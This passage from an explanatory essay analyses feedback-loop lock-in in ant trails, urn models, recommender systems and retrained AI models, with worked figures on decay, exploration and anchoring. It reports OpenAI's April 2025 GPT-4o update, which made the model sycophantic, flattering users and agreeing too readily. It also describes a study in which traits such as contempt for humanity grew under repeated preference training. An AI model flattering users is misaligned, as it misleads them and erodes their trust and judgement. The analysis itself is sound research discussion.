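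Wei and colleagues proved that if a model is trained only on users' picks, any possible output can take over, leaving a model that produces nothing else and users who want nothing else. An output will take over if it has a large enough head start in both the model and the users' taste. The researchers call this winner lock-in. In an experiment with an image generator and ten kinds of picture, when simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Cats took over instead when the users initially preferred them.

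The model would probably have collapsed even if the users' tastes had been fixed. The simulated users wanted aeroplanes from the start, and changing how fast their tastes moved had little effect on whether the model collapsed. Moving tastes do affect which outputs can take over. If tastes are fixed, the output that takes over is at least something that users liked to begin with, but if tastes can move, users may come to like an output because the model produces it so often, and then no users remain who would ask for anything else.

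Independent data prevented the collapse. When 90 per cent of each training set came from a fixed collection of real pictures, all ten kinds stayed about equally common, whichever one the users had preferred at first. Wei and colleagues also proved that enough such data leads to the same end state from any starting point. With the experiment's settings, however, their proof applies only if fewer than about one training picture in ten billion comes from users' picks, far below the one in ten used in the experiment.

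Disagreement among users can help keep a model's output varied even without real data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) consider two groups of users with different but fixed tastes. Each group mostly reinforces its own favourites, but some of its picks also help the other group's. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage and express it as a number between 0 and 1. They prove that the model keeps producing both kinds of favourite if each group's share of the picks exceeds the leakage from its picks to the other group's favourites. For example, if a group makes 30 per cent of the picks and leakage is 0.1 in both directions, its favourites eventually make up between 22 and 33 per cent of the output.

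Minorities fared worse in their experiment with the same ten kinds of picture. They measured diversity by entropy, which can be converted into the number of equally common kinds that would be just as diverse. Two groups of equal size preserved the equivalent of 3.0 kinds. A 40–60 split preserved 2.2, and a 30–70 split preserved 1.04, about the same as a single taste. Five equal groups preserved 5.4. The proof assumes perfect retraining and a very large number of candidates to choose from, so a group that should survive according to the proof may still lose out in practice.

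Falahati and colleagues also found, in a simpler simulation, that diversity dropped sharply when the two groups had similar tastes. If both groups' tastes drift toward the same model's output, as Wei and colleagues assume, they also drift toward each other. The disagreement that protects the model from collapse could then disappear over time, but neither experiment tested this combination.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

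One turn of such a loop took place in public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. During training, engineers score a model's answers with several reward signals and adjust the model to produce more high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

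OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers, so it was a poor check for errors in that signal. The expert testers' impressions were closer to independent evidence.

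The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

This case documents the path from users' ratings to a worse model, but not the loop repeating, because OpenAI withdrew the version within days and has not reported training a later model on the ratings that version received. A company that trains on accepted suggestions and releases a new version every five hours could have completed the loop a dozen times over that weekend. The update also combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Users may also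 have liked agreeable answers all along, in which case their judgement had not changed.

Whether further rounds would have made things worse depends partly on how flattery affects the people who rate it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers made people trust, prefer and depend on the AI more, and made them less willing to take responsibility in conflicts with others. If that effect lasts, the next round of ratings would come from people who trust the model more. In Qiu and colleagues' equations, higher trust moves the group closer to the threshold.

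## Whether letting old traces decay frees the system

Every trap described so far depends on old traces, such as the scent on the long branch or the first balls in the urn. Letting those traces decay gives new ones more weight without changing what the new ones contain, so it can either speed up a recovery or complete a lock-in.

### Evaporation in ants and in algorithms

How long an ant trail lasts depends on the species, the kind of scent and the ground. *Pheromone trail decay rates on different substrates in the Pharaoh's ant* (Jeanson, Ratnieks and Deneubourg, 2003) describes an experiment in which colonies were given a sugar feeder 30 centimetres from the nest, past a fork in the path. For 20 minutes, about 60 ants a minute marked the only open branch. The researchers then stopped the ants from adding scent and opened both branches. At first, 80 per cent of the ants took the marked branch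 on plastic and 70 per cent on newspaper. The preference disappeared within 25 minutes on plastic and 8 on newspaper, which gave estimated half-lives of about nine and three minutes. By those figures, the ants stopped favouring the trail when roughly 15 per cent of the scent was left.

The same species also uses a longer-lasting attractive scent and a repellent one. Robinson, Green and Jenner (2008), in *Decay rates of attractive and repellent pheromones*, found that the scents fade at different rates, with the repellent affecting ants for 78 minutes and the short-lived attractive scent for 33.

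Ant colony optimisation, the family of search algorithms modelled on ant trails, includes evaporation in its basic rule. Simulated ants build routes through a network, preferring links with strong trails. After each round, the program updates every link:

new trail = (1 − ρ) × old trail + new deposits

*TrailMap*, which applies the rule every hour to match members of online support communities with helpers, says evaporation keeps the system from becoming "permanently locked into outdated pathways". This is a common claim, but programmers also know of a problem called stagnation, in which all the simulated ants build the same route and the search finds nothing new.

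Evaporation doesn't prevent stagnation because the update rule shrinks every trail by the same proportion. Suppose two links have trails of 900 and 100. If 10 per cent evaporates, 810 and 90 remain, and the stronger link still has 90 per cent of the total. Most new deposits then go to the link that most ants used. At that rate, a link that no ant uses for 50 rounds loses 99.5 per cent of its trail. Some versions of the algorithm set a minimum trail strength so that evaporation doesn't erase the alternative.

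Evaporation would reduce a strong trail's share if strong trails lost a larger fraction than weak ones. This happens in Manoj and Prasath's exact equation for the scent-like quantity Z, where the fraction lost grows with the logarithm of Z. If the trail of 900 lost 10 per cent under such a rule, the trail of 100 would lose only 6.8 per cent, and the stronger trail's share would fall from 90 to 89.7 per cent. However, deposits in that equation also grow with the existing trail, which works in the other direction.

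Real ants are also somewhat attracted to an unmarked branch, and this attraction, the constant k in Deneubourg's choice function, doesn't evaporate. With the values for Argentine ants, a small lead grows only while the two branches together hold more than 40 crossings' worth of scent. Evaporation fast enough to keep the total below 40 would prevent lock-in. At the lightest traffic in the bridge trials, about 32 ants a minute, the scent's half-life would have to be under 52 seconds. Estimates for Argentine ants start at 30 minutes, which would let the total settle above 1,300.

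### The urn with decay

Engineers make a model forget in several ways. A sliding window keeps only the most recent traces, such as the past week's trips. Recency weights keep every trace but count older ones for less. A company may also delete old data to save money or protect privacy. Finally, engineers can reset the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and start training again from an earlier version. Unlike the other three methods, a reset doesn't change the training data.

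To see what recency weights do by themselves, take the urn in which each colour's chance of being drawn equals its share of the balls. After each draw, reduce the weight of every old ball by a fraction ρ and add a new ball of the drawn colour with a weight of 1. The total weight settles at 1/ρ, so from then on each new ball makes up a fraction ρ of the total. If red's share is x, its next share is

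(1 − ρ)x + ρ if red is drawn

(1 − ρ)x if black is drawn

Red comes up with probability x, so its expected next share is

x × [(1 − ρ)x + ρ] + (1 − x) × (1 − ρ)x = x

Decay therefore doesn't change red's share on average. But the steps don't shrink over time. With ρ = 0.01 and red at 60 per cent, each draw moves the share up by 0.4 points or down by 0.6, whether it is the hundredth draw or the millionth. Without decay the share settles partway, but with decay it keeps wandering until it approaches 0 or 100 per cent, where the steps vanish. Because the expected share never changes, red's chance of taking over equals its starting share.

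With decay alone, one district thus ends up with all the patrols rather than just a larger share. In the Oakland example with equal crime rates, the district that would keep about 62 per cent of the patrols without decay has a 62 per cent chance of ending up with all of them and a 38 per cent chance of ending up with none.

The speed of lock-in depends on ρ. The product x(1 − x) measures how far the urn is from lock-in, since it is largest at an even split and zero when the urn is all one colour. Each draw multiplies its expected value by 1 − ρ², so it halves in about 69 draws if ρ is 0.1, in 6,900 if ρ is 0.01 and in 690,000 if ρ is 0.001. Fast decay therefore locks the system in quickly, but slow decay may do no visible harm during a product's life.

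Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, cite a stronger result by H. Rubin. In a Pólya urn that discounts the past, only one colour is ever drawn after some point. This happens because a colour that isn't drawn loses a fraction ρ of its share at every step, so a colour with share x has at most an x/ρ chance of ever being drawn again. With ρ = 0.01, a colour whose share has fallen to 0.1 per cent has at most about a 10 per cent chance of returning. Without decay, it would be certain to return eventually.

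With a sliding window, an option's share falls to exactly zero once its last trace leaves the window, as happened to restaurants without recent visits in Weng and colleagues' simulation. *Reinforcement with Fading Memories* (2019) points out that deleting stored rewards at random can leave none at all, whereas a fixed discount never quite erases anything. An empty record would give every option a new start, but a system that holds hundreds of traces would practically never lose them all.

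### Why slow decay can look harmless

Pemantle and Skyrms also studied a system that can take a long time to lock in. In their game, each player in a group picks two others to meet at every step, favouring those it has met before, and every meeting is equally rewarding. All past meetings lose a fraction ρ of their weight at each step. With six players and ρ = 0.5, all 1,000 simulated groups split into two closed cliques of three. Within a million steps, 994 groups had split at ρ = 0.4, 13 at ρ = 0.3 and none at ρ = 0.2.

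Pemantle and Skyrms proved that the group always breaks into cliques eventually, at any rate of decay ρ. Simulations alone might suggest that decay below some rate is safe, and the pair explain why in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*. Without decay, the players' choices push the group back toward a state in which everyone meets everyone. With slow decay, the group behaves the same way for a very long time, then abruptly breaks into cliques. The expected wait grows exponentially with 1/ρ, so halving ρ roughly squares it.

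Nothing in the ordinary urn pushes it back toward an even split, so halving ρ only quadruples the time it takes to lock in. Before deciding how fast traces should decay, engineers therefore need to know whether anything in their system favours the losing options. If something does, slow decay is nearly harmless; otherwise, ρ only determines when the system locks in.

### Learning only from successes

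In the urns above, every choice has the same effect on later choices, so a better option has no advantage. Suppose instead that a system learns only from successes. It chooses between two options, one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Their shares change only after a success, when the chosen option's share moves a fraction ρ of the way toward 100 per cent.

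Psychologists have modelled learning with this kind of rule, named after Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, since the 1950s. In *From Pheromones to Policies*, Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025) showed that a rule of the same form updates each site's share in a model of worms that mark feeding sites with scent.

Let x be the better option's share. Each choice raises it by an average of

ρ × (0.6 − 0.5) × x(1 − x)

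so the average now moves in the right direction. The random steps are still of size ρ, however, and can eliminate the better option before its advantage adds up. If we treat many small steps as a continuous random motion, which is called a diffusion approximation, the better option's chance of taking over is about

(1 − e^(−cx)) / (1 − e^(−c)), where c = 2 × 0.1 / (0.55ρ)

The 0.55 is the average of the two success rates. The table shows what happens when the better option starts with only 10 per cent of the choices, as it might after an early error. The last column shows how many choices it would take, ignoring chance, for the better option to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

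| ρ | Chance that the better option takes over | Choices needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 220 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 440 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 880 |
| 0.02 | 84% | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 4,400 |

If the system recorded every choice equally, whether or not it succeeded, the better option would have a 10 per cent chance of winning out at any rate of decay. Recording only successes raises that chance to 97 per cent if the system forgets slowly. At a decay rate of ρ = 0.1, a few lucky successes for the worse option are enough to eliminate the better one. Faster forgetting makes the system settle on an option sooner and increases the chance that it settles on the worse one.

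The advice is different when the environment can change. Vellinger and colleagues simulated worms choosing among three sites and moved the food from one site to another after 100 rounds. In their model, a smaller memory of past choices represented faster evaporation of the worms' scent. When the memory held 350 choices, the swarm moved to the new food in only 13 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the worms' own scent kept them at a site with no food left. When the memory was small, the swarm moved easily, however long it had spent at the old site. Increasing the memory beyond about 400 choices made little further difference.

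Rapid forgetting worked there because the simulated worms could also sense the food directly, so they could find the new site once the old scent faded. The trip-counting app has no source of information besides earlier choices, so its weekly forgetting doesn't help. A second source of guidance also freed the swarm in the trapped runs, where all 100 runs succeeded when a tenth of the worms ignored the scent.

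### Keeping old data or discarding it

Forgetting is more useful when each new batch contains some independent data. In the version of the navigation app that recommends A only to the share of drivers who took it the week before, trips on A drop below 10 per cent in the eleventh week. If the app used all past trips instead, the early ones would keep it recommending A, and trips on A would take nearly 300 years to fall that far.

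Hardt proves a general version of this for language models that learn from a mixture of real text and the previous version's output. If engineers train each version only on 10 per cent fresh real text and 90 per cent output from the latest model, each version has 90 per cent of the previous version's error. After 22 rounds, the error falls to about a tenth of its original size.

If the engineers add the same mixture to a growing pool and train on all of it, the fresh text in the hundredth round makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the pool. Hardt shows that the error remaining after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), where 0.1 is the fresh share of each addition. If the original pool was as large as one round's addition, 76 per cent of the error remains after 22 rounds, and a tenfold reduction would take about 15 billion rounds.

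Only the fresh text corrects the error. Without any in the mixture, the model in Hardt's equations would never change, and discarding old data would preserve the error exactly. Forgetting therefore works only if some fresh data comes in, though how much a system needs is a separate question.

These results seem to contradict a well-known finding about model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of stories, as large as the original set, to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse at predicting stories from the original data set. When the researchers kept the original stories and all later ones, the models did as well as the first or better. The larger pool does not fully explain this, because models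 still got worse, though more slowly, when the old stories were replaced with a set of new ones as large as the accumulated pool.

Molecule models gave a similar result. With face images, keeping the data only slowed the decline, and later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

The mathematics shows why keeping data helped. Each round adds random errors, because a finite sample never matches its source exactly. In a simple linear model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues take a first model trained on real data and let each later model learn from the output of earlier ones. If new data replace old data, the random errors add up, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the pool when it arrives. Its effect on the squared error is therefore smaller by a factor of i², and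 the total is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a large family of statistical models.

Hardt's calculation omits sampling noise, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear model starts from real data with no systematic error. Sampling noise and systematic error therefore require opposite policies, as the table shows for 22 rounds.

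| Training data | Inherited error left, with 10% fresh data in each round | Squared error from sampling noise, with no fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 10% of the original | 22 times the first model's |
| Everything so far | 76% of the original | 1.6 times the first model's |

Random errors differ from batch to batch, so they partly cancel out when engineers keep many batches. An inherited error skews every batch in the same direction, so keeping more batches preserves it. Accumulating data therefore keeps the model close to its starting point, which helps if the original data was accurate but makes errors in that data harder to correct.

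With some fresh data, the noise from discarding old traces is more tolerable. If each model inherits 90 per cent of the previous one's error and adds its own sampling noise, the squared error from noise levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single round. The noise still reduces accuracy, while the inherited error continues to fade. Engineers can reduce the noise with larger batches, but that wouldn't remove a systematic error.

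Many systems use something in between. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) describes a training procedure that keeps up to three recent collections of data and also retrains the model on older examples. Such a window averages out some noise and eventually drops an old mistake.

Age is a poor guide to which data to drop, though, since the oldest records may be the only ones the model has not influenced. In Adam and colleagues' hospital simulations, refitting on the past year alone discarded those records. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) shows mathematically that if only the first round of data is real and the rest is the model's own output, giving all the weight to the first round is more accurate than weighting every round equally. In the linear example, this would reduce the factor from 1.645 to 1.

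The best rule would therefore weight data by how independent they are of the model, regardless of age. Dey and Donoho discuss such weights but note how hard it is to tell real data from synthetic. This is easier for a company working with its own logs if it records when each version of the model went live and what that version recommended. For the trip-counting app, the rule would mean deleting data from the first weeks after launch.

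### Restarting from the initial model

Deleting a trace from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the model's weights carry that influence forward if engineers keep training the same model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares two training setups. In one, every round starts from a model trained on human text. In the other, each round continues from the previous model, so even after the researchers discard the old synthetic data, "their influence persists through the model parameters".

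Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether letting old traces decay affects a model's character. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism, a blissful mystical tone or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' answers. Another language model scored how strongly each new model showed its trait, from 1 to 100.

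One series of experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to represent users who always prefer the newest version. When each cycle continued from the previous model, optimism and bliss grew with each cycle, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice barely grew.

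When each cycle instead restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a large data set in each cycle and a learning rate that stayed constant instead of falling during training. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

A restart makes this difference because the preference data always push in the same direction, away from the initial model and toward the latest one. A model that continues from its predecessor accumulates these pushes, while a restarted model receives only one. However, when Roe and colleagues ran a further test in which they repeatedly trained one model on documents it had written, without any preferences or restarts, they found no significant growth, so continuing from the old weights did not cause growth by itself.

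Restarts also don't remove a trait that is already in the data. In another series, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the initial model to imitate the previous model's answers, so only those answers carried over between cycles. With enough examples, the blissful tone stayed about equally strong for at least 20 cycles. With less data, the results were erratic. A model given 24 starting examples of optimism became more optimistic over the cycles, but with 26 the trait almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the models learned from documents instead of answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

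Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many preference cycles a company builds on one another. The evidence comes from small models, tested with only 12 questions per trait, and from simulated users who never tire of the newest answers. Real users might object once the flattery or optimism became absurd, but possibly too late, because the models that changed under continual preference training often remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

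## Keeping unchosen options in the record

Decay can't bring back an option whose share has reached zero, because zero times any factor is still zero. Reweighting can't either, because an option without traces has nothing to weight. If every driver follows the advice to take route A, the app with the stopwatch will never time route B, even if it deletes its log every night. An option with a share of zero can return only if something other than the traces leads somebody to try it.

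The simplest way to arrange this is an exploration rate ε above zero.

### How much random choice is enough

In the urn with decay, red's share x wanders until one colour takes over. Now let the system pick red or black at random in a share ε of draws. Red then comes up with probability

(1 − ε)x + ε/2

and each draw changes red's share by an average of

ρε × (½ − x)

This pulls the share toward one half. The pull is weak, and random steps of about size ρ work against it. If both rates are small and the options are equally good, the diffusion approximation gives the share's long-run distribution. The probability of finding the share near x is proportional to

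[x(1 − x)]^(ε/ρ − 1)

Statisticians call this a Beta(ε/ρ, ε/ρ) distribution. When ε is below ρ, the exponent is negative and the share is usually near 0 or 100 per cent, but when ε is above ρ, it is mostly near the middle. The table shows the case ρ = 0.01.

| Exploration rate ε | Time during which one option has over 90% of the record | Draws until an uneven split is, on average, half as uneven |
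|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 35,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 6,900 |
| 5% | 0.2% | 1,400 |

The exploration rate (ε) a system needs depends on how fast it forgets. A company that doubles its decay rate has to double ε to keep the same balance. Even at 0.2 per cent, neither option disappears permanently.

This urn responds to the shares in proportion. If the response is steeper, as in Deneubourg's choice function with n = 2 and a negligible k, random choice achieves much less. Once many traces have built up, the weaker of two equal branches settles at a share of

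[1 − √(1 − 2ε)] / 2

With ε at 10 per cent, that is 5.3 per cent of the traffic, hardly more than the 5 per cent that random choices alone supply. The lock-in disappears only when ε reaches 50 per cent.

The trip-counting app needs even more randomness. If it gives a share ε of its thousand drivers random advice and 80 per cent of drivers follow the advice they get, B gets 200 + 400ε trips a week, which is a majority only if ε is above 75 per cent. A much smaller share is enough if the engineers count only the drivers who got random advice. With ε at 2 per cent, there are 20 of them. On average, the 16 who follow the advice split evenly and the four who know the area choose B, so B wins by 12 trips to 8. A few weeks of such trips would be enough to establish B's lead. A small number of random trials can therefore fill in a missing record, but they can correct a distorted one only if the engineers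 analyse them separately.

### Limits on trail strength

In *MAX–MIN Ant System*, Stützle and Hoos (2000) set a minimum on the strength of each trail rather than on the chance of choosing each option. They tested their algorithm mainly on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the standard runs, 2 per cent of every trail evaporates after each round, and only one simulated ant adds to the trails, usually the one with the shortest tour of that round. This concentrates the search on good links but makes stagnation more likely. The program therefore raises any trail below the minimum and lowers any trail above a maximum. It also starts every trail at the maximum, so that early differences between links grow slowly.

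Stützle and Hoos set the minimum trail strength by deciding how often an ant should rebuild the best known tour once the trails have settled. For 100 cities and a target of 5 per cent, an ant makes about a hundred choices per tour, so it should pick the best tour's link each time with a probability of 0.05^(1/100), or about 97 per cent. If the ant has 50 cities to choose from at an average step, and the calculation ignores what ants know about distances, the minimum is about 1/1,600 of the maximum. Each alternative is very unlikely, but the ant picks one of them at about 3 per cent of its choices, so 19 tours in 20 differ from the best known one.

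With this minimum, the program's tours of 318 cities were on average 0.75 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour, compared with 1.43 per cent without it. The minimum made no difference with 51 cities. It helped most under the greediest rule, which always reinforced the best tour found since the start of the run. Under that rule, the tours of 318 cities were 2.1 per cent too long with the minimum and 6.0 per cent too long without it.

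Stützle and Hoos also tried restarts, in a version of the program that improved each tour by exchanging links. When nearly all trails outside the best tour had fallen to the minimum and 50 rounds had passed without improvement, the program reset every trail to the maximum. Unlike evaporation, this brings lost options back, because it gives every link a positive trail again. The most successful variant also set the old best tour aside for a while. It found the shortest tour through the 318 cities in all 25 runs, whereas tours found without restarts were on average 0.08 per cent too long. On the largest problem, with 1,577 cities, the program did better without restarts.

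Keeping every trace above a minimum strength does not always keep a system exploring. Matthews (2008), in *Improved Lower Limits for Pheromone Trails in Ant Colony Optimization*, points out that stagnation still occurs with the recommended limits when ants respond more than proportionally to the trails. In the example with 100 cities, if the ants respond to the square of trail strength, an alternative at 1/1,600 of the maximum strength has only about 1/2,600,000 of the pull, and an ant rebuilds the same tour 99.8 per cent of the time. Engineers who want a guaranteed exploration rate should therefore set it at the last step, where the system makes its choice.

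### Ants that take the wrong turn

Real ants may find better food by mistake, when a worker loses the trail or turns the wrong way at a fork. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* credits Deneubourg and colleagues with the idea that such errors can benefit the colony, and adds that there may be an optimal rate of error. The colony needs enough errors to discover better food, but few enough that the trail remains useful.

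In *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments*, Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues (2009) studied colonies of the big-headed ant (*Pheidole megacephala*) under changing foraging conditions. Unlike many other species that recruit by scent trails, these colonies could settle on the better of two food sources. Meyer, Beekman and Dussutour (2008) report in *Noise-Induced Adaptive Decision-Making in Ant-Foraging* that existing foraging models had not predicted such quick adaptation. They added continuous random motion to the models, much like the diffusion approximation for the urn. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* applies the idea to a slime mould and attributes the benefit of noise to general mathematical properties of such systems, not to anything peculiar to ants.

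The argument for noise relies heavily on these models, which are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied how often ants make mistakes. Other species also have different ways to escape being locked into one food source. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, found that crowding at the feeders kept black garden ant colonies flexible. When too many ants arrived at one feeder, some went elsewhere, so the colony kept using both. Crowding doesn't limit a popular video in this way, because a million people can watch it at once.

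### Shuffled search results

A search engine that ranks pages by popularity lists a new page near the bottom, where hardly anyone finds it. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, call this the entrenchment problem. In their model, a page's popularity is its quality multiplied by the share of users who have seen it. Popularity therefore equals quality once every user has seen the page, and understates it until then. Visits drop steeply with rank in the model, which uses logs from the search engine AltaVista to give the page in tenth place about 3 per cent as many visits as the top page.

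One remedy is for the search engine to set aside the pages that no monitored user has visited yet, shuffle them, and give each place in the results a 10 per cent chance of being filled by one of them. The engine can exempt first place, so that a search for a university still leads with its home page.

Pandey and colleagues simulated a topic with 10,000 pages, 1,000 users and 1,000 visits a day. Under strict popularity ranking, most of the best pages were almost unknown for most of their lives, but with random promotion nearly everyone knew them for most of that time. A promotion rate of 10 per cent gave most of the possible gain in the average quality of the pages users visited. Promoting only unvisited pages worked better than promoting any page, because it didn't use trials on pages users already knew. When an average page got 1,000 visits a day, random promotion was unnecessary.

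Pandey and colleagues also ran a live test, in which 962 volunteers rated jokes and quotations over 45 days. One group saw items ranked strictly by popularity, and the other saw a ranking with new items inserted just below 20th place. The share of "funny" votes was about 60 per cent higher in the second group. This result supports giving new items a higher position, but the test didn't include random positions. Pandey and colleagues prefer random positions for real search engines because users could learn to skip a fixed one.

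### Random traffic in working recommenders

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, inserts random videos into its feeds. It first did so for two weeks to produce a public data set, KuaiRand. According to *When Category Means Move* (2026), each request for a list of videos had a fixed but undisclosed chance of triggering a trial, in which the system replaced one listed video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Kuaishou had already removed spam such as advertisements from the pool, deliberately leaving those items with a propensity of zero.

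*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has since made random insertion permanent. The company keeps reactions to random videos separate from the ordinary log and trains one part of the model on each. On a public collection of song ratings, a model trained only on songs that users had picked had an AUC, averaged over users, of 0.646 for randomly chosen songs, and the new method raised it to 0.684. For songs that users had picked, the AUC fell from 0.657 to 0.654. In a live test on 10 per cent of Kuaishou's traffic, the number of daily users rose by 0.07 per cent. That test compared the whole method with the existing system, so it can't show how much the random videos contributed.

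Other platforms have measured how exploration affects their users and creators. *Online Matching* (2023) describes an experiment that explored a large collection of new videos on 6 per cent of a platform's traffic. Overall engagement dropped by 0.05 per cent, but according to the study, too many poor videos can cause a very bad experience. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), a platform reserved one slot for new videos for a month. Users spent slightly less time on the platform, but creators uploaded more.

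An ordinary A/B test would miss much of the benefit of exploration. If the test group discovers a good video, its clicks make the video popular with the control group too, and the difference between the groups disappears. These teams therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could discover only its own videos. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), a three-month study on a platform with billions of users, used the same design and found that exploration brought more new and rarely watched videos into circulation, which improved users' experience in the long run.

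Exploration can use past results, as in Thompson sampling, which gives fewer trials to items that do badly. However, engineers often start it with the assumption that a new item's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that this is too optimistic for services where most items rarely succeed, so weak new items are shown too often. The paper's method adjusts the starting assumption to produce a chosen exploration rate.

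Some systems explore alternatives without showing them to users. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that reconfigures a live online service. One branch generates such alternatives for training, and a fixed learned model estimates how good they would have been. This protects users but produces no new data on their behaviour, so these trials can't reveal any error the scoring model has inherited.

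### When retraining is greedy

Engineers who don't plan any exploration may hope that users will explore for them. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers people who make several attempts at a task with an AI, such as generating an image, and keep the best result. They explore during these attempts but may be mostly short-sighted over longer periods.

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, analyses what happens when users adapt their prompts to an AI and developers retrain it greedily, meaning that they fit each version to the data so far without setting aside any trials for exploration. A prompt doesn't fully reveal what its author wants. The paper deliberately studies the favourable case, in which the AI has the same objective as its users, so any failure must have a cause other than an incentive to flatter users or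 serve them addictive content.

They find two failures. In the first, the system explores too little and settles on a poor outcome instead of reaching the best equilibrium. An equilibrium is a combination of user habits and AI behaviour that neither side has a reason to change on its own. This failure has a positive probability in every instance of the problem. In the second, the system ends up strictly worse than it was before any retraining. This failure affects a substantial set of instances.

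Bad luck alone can entrench a mistake, even when users do not adapt. Suppose one style of answer succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and developers try each three times. There is a 6.4 per cent chance that the better style fails all three times and an 87.5 per cent chance that the worse one succeeds at least once. Both happen in 5.6 per cent of cases, leaving the better style with an average of zero and the worse one with an average above zero. A greedy system then uses the worse style forever, because its average can never fall to zero and the better one is never tried again. If the system was using the better style before the trials, they have made it worse. Users can add to the problem by avoiding a prompt that once got a bad answer, which removes the chance to correct it.

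The result on stalling shows that aligned incentives and further retraining don't guarantee the best outcome. The probability of stalling is positive but could be tiny, so the result doesn't imply that most systems will fail. In the simple example, any fixed exploration rate would eventually give the better style enough trials to recover.

### Anchoring to a fixed distribution

A generative model can explore without a coin toss if each retraining pulls it back toward something that doesn't change. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study a model that generates candidates, such as mathematical proofs, while a verifier accepts or rejects them. Accepted candidates go into an archive, which then influences the next version. Without an anchor, the rule is

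next probability ∝ current probability × e^(η × score)

where η is the strength of reinforcement and the score is higher for candidates that the archive favours. If an accepted proof always scores one point more than an undiscovered one, the undiscovered proof's relative chance shrinks by a factor of e^(−η) every round.

Suppose η is 0.1, the accepted proof starts with a 50 per cent chance of being the next output, and the undiscovered one starts with 0.5 per cent. If the model makes one attempt per round, the undiscovered proof's chances over all future rounds add up to less than 11 per cent. The model will probably never find it, even though no rule excluded it.

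The anchored version mixes in a base distribution B, which might come from the original model or from replaying the original data:

next probability ∝ (current probability)^(1/(1+λ)) × B^(λ/(1+λ)) × e^(η × score/(1+λ))

Here λ is the strength of the anchor. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the anchor limits how far past advantages can accumulate. If the model starts at B and scores differ by at most one point, no candidate's probability ever falls below e^(−η/λ) times its probability under B. With η and λ both at 0.1, the undiscovered proof keeps at least 37 per cent of its original chance in every round, or 0.18 per cent per attempt, so the model is certain to generate it eventually. The model eventually finds every valid proof if there are finitely many, B gives each a positive probability, the archive loses nothing, and the verifier never accepts a false proof and has at least some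 minimum chance of accepting a true one.

"Eventually" can mean an impractically long time for a proof that B makes very unlikely. The rule also multiplies probabilities, so a candidate with a probability of zero stays at zero, as in the urn. Avestimehr and colleagues note that reaching such a candidate requires a way to add new possibilities, such as mutation, broader exploration or human guidance. The anchor also leaves false proofs in the archive, and if B itself favours a mistake, a strong anchor will keep pulling the model back toward it.

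### Who bears the cost

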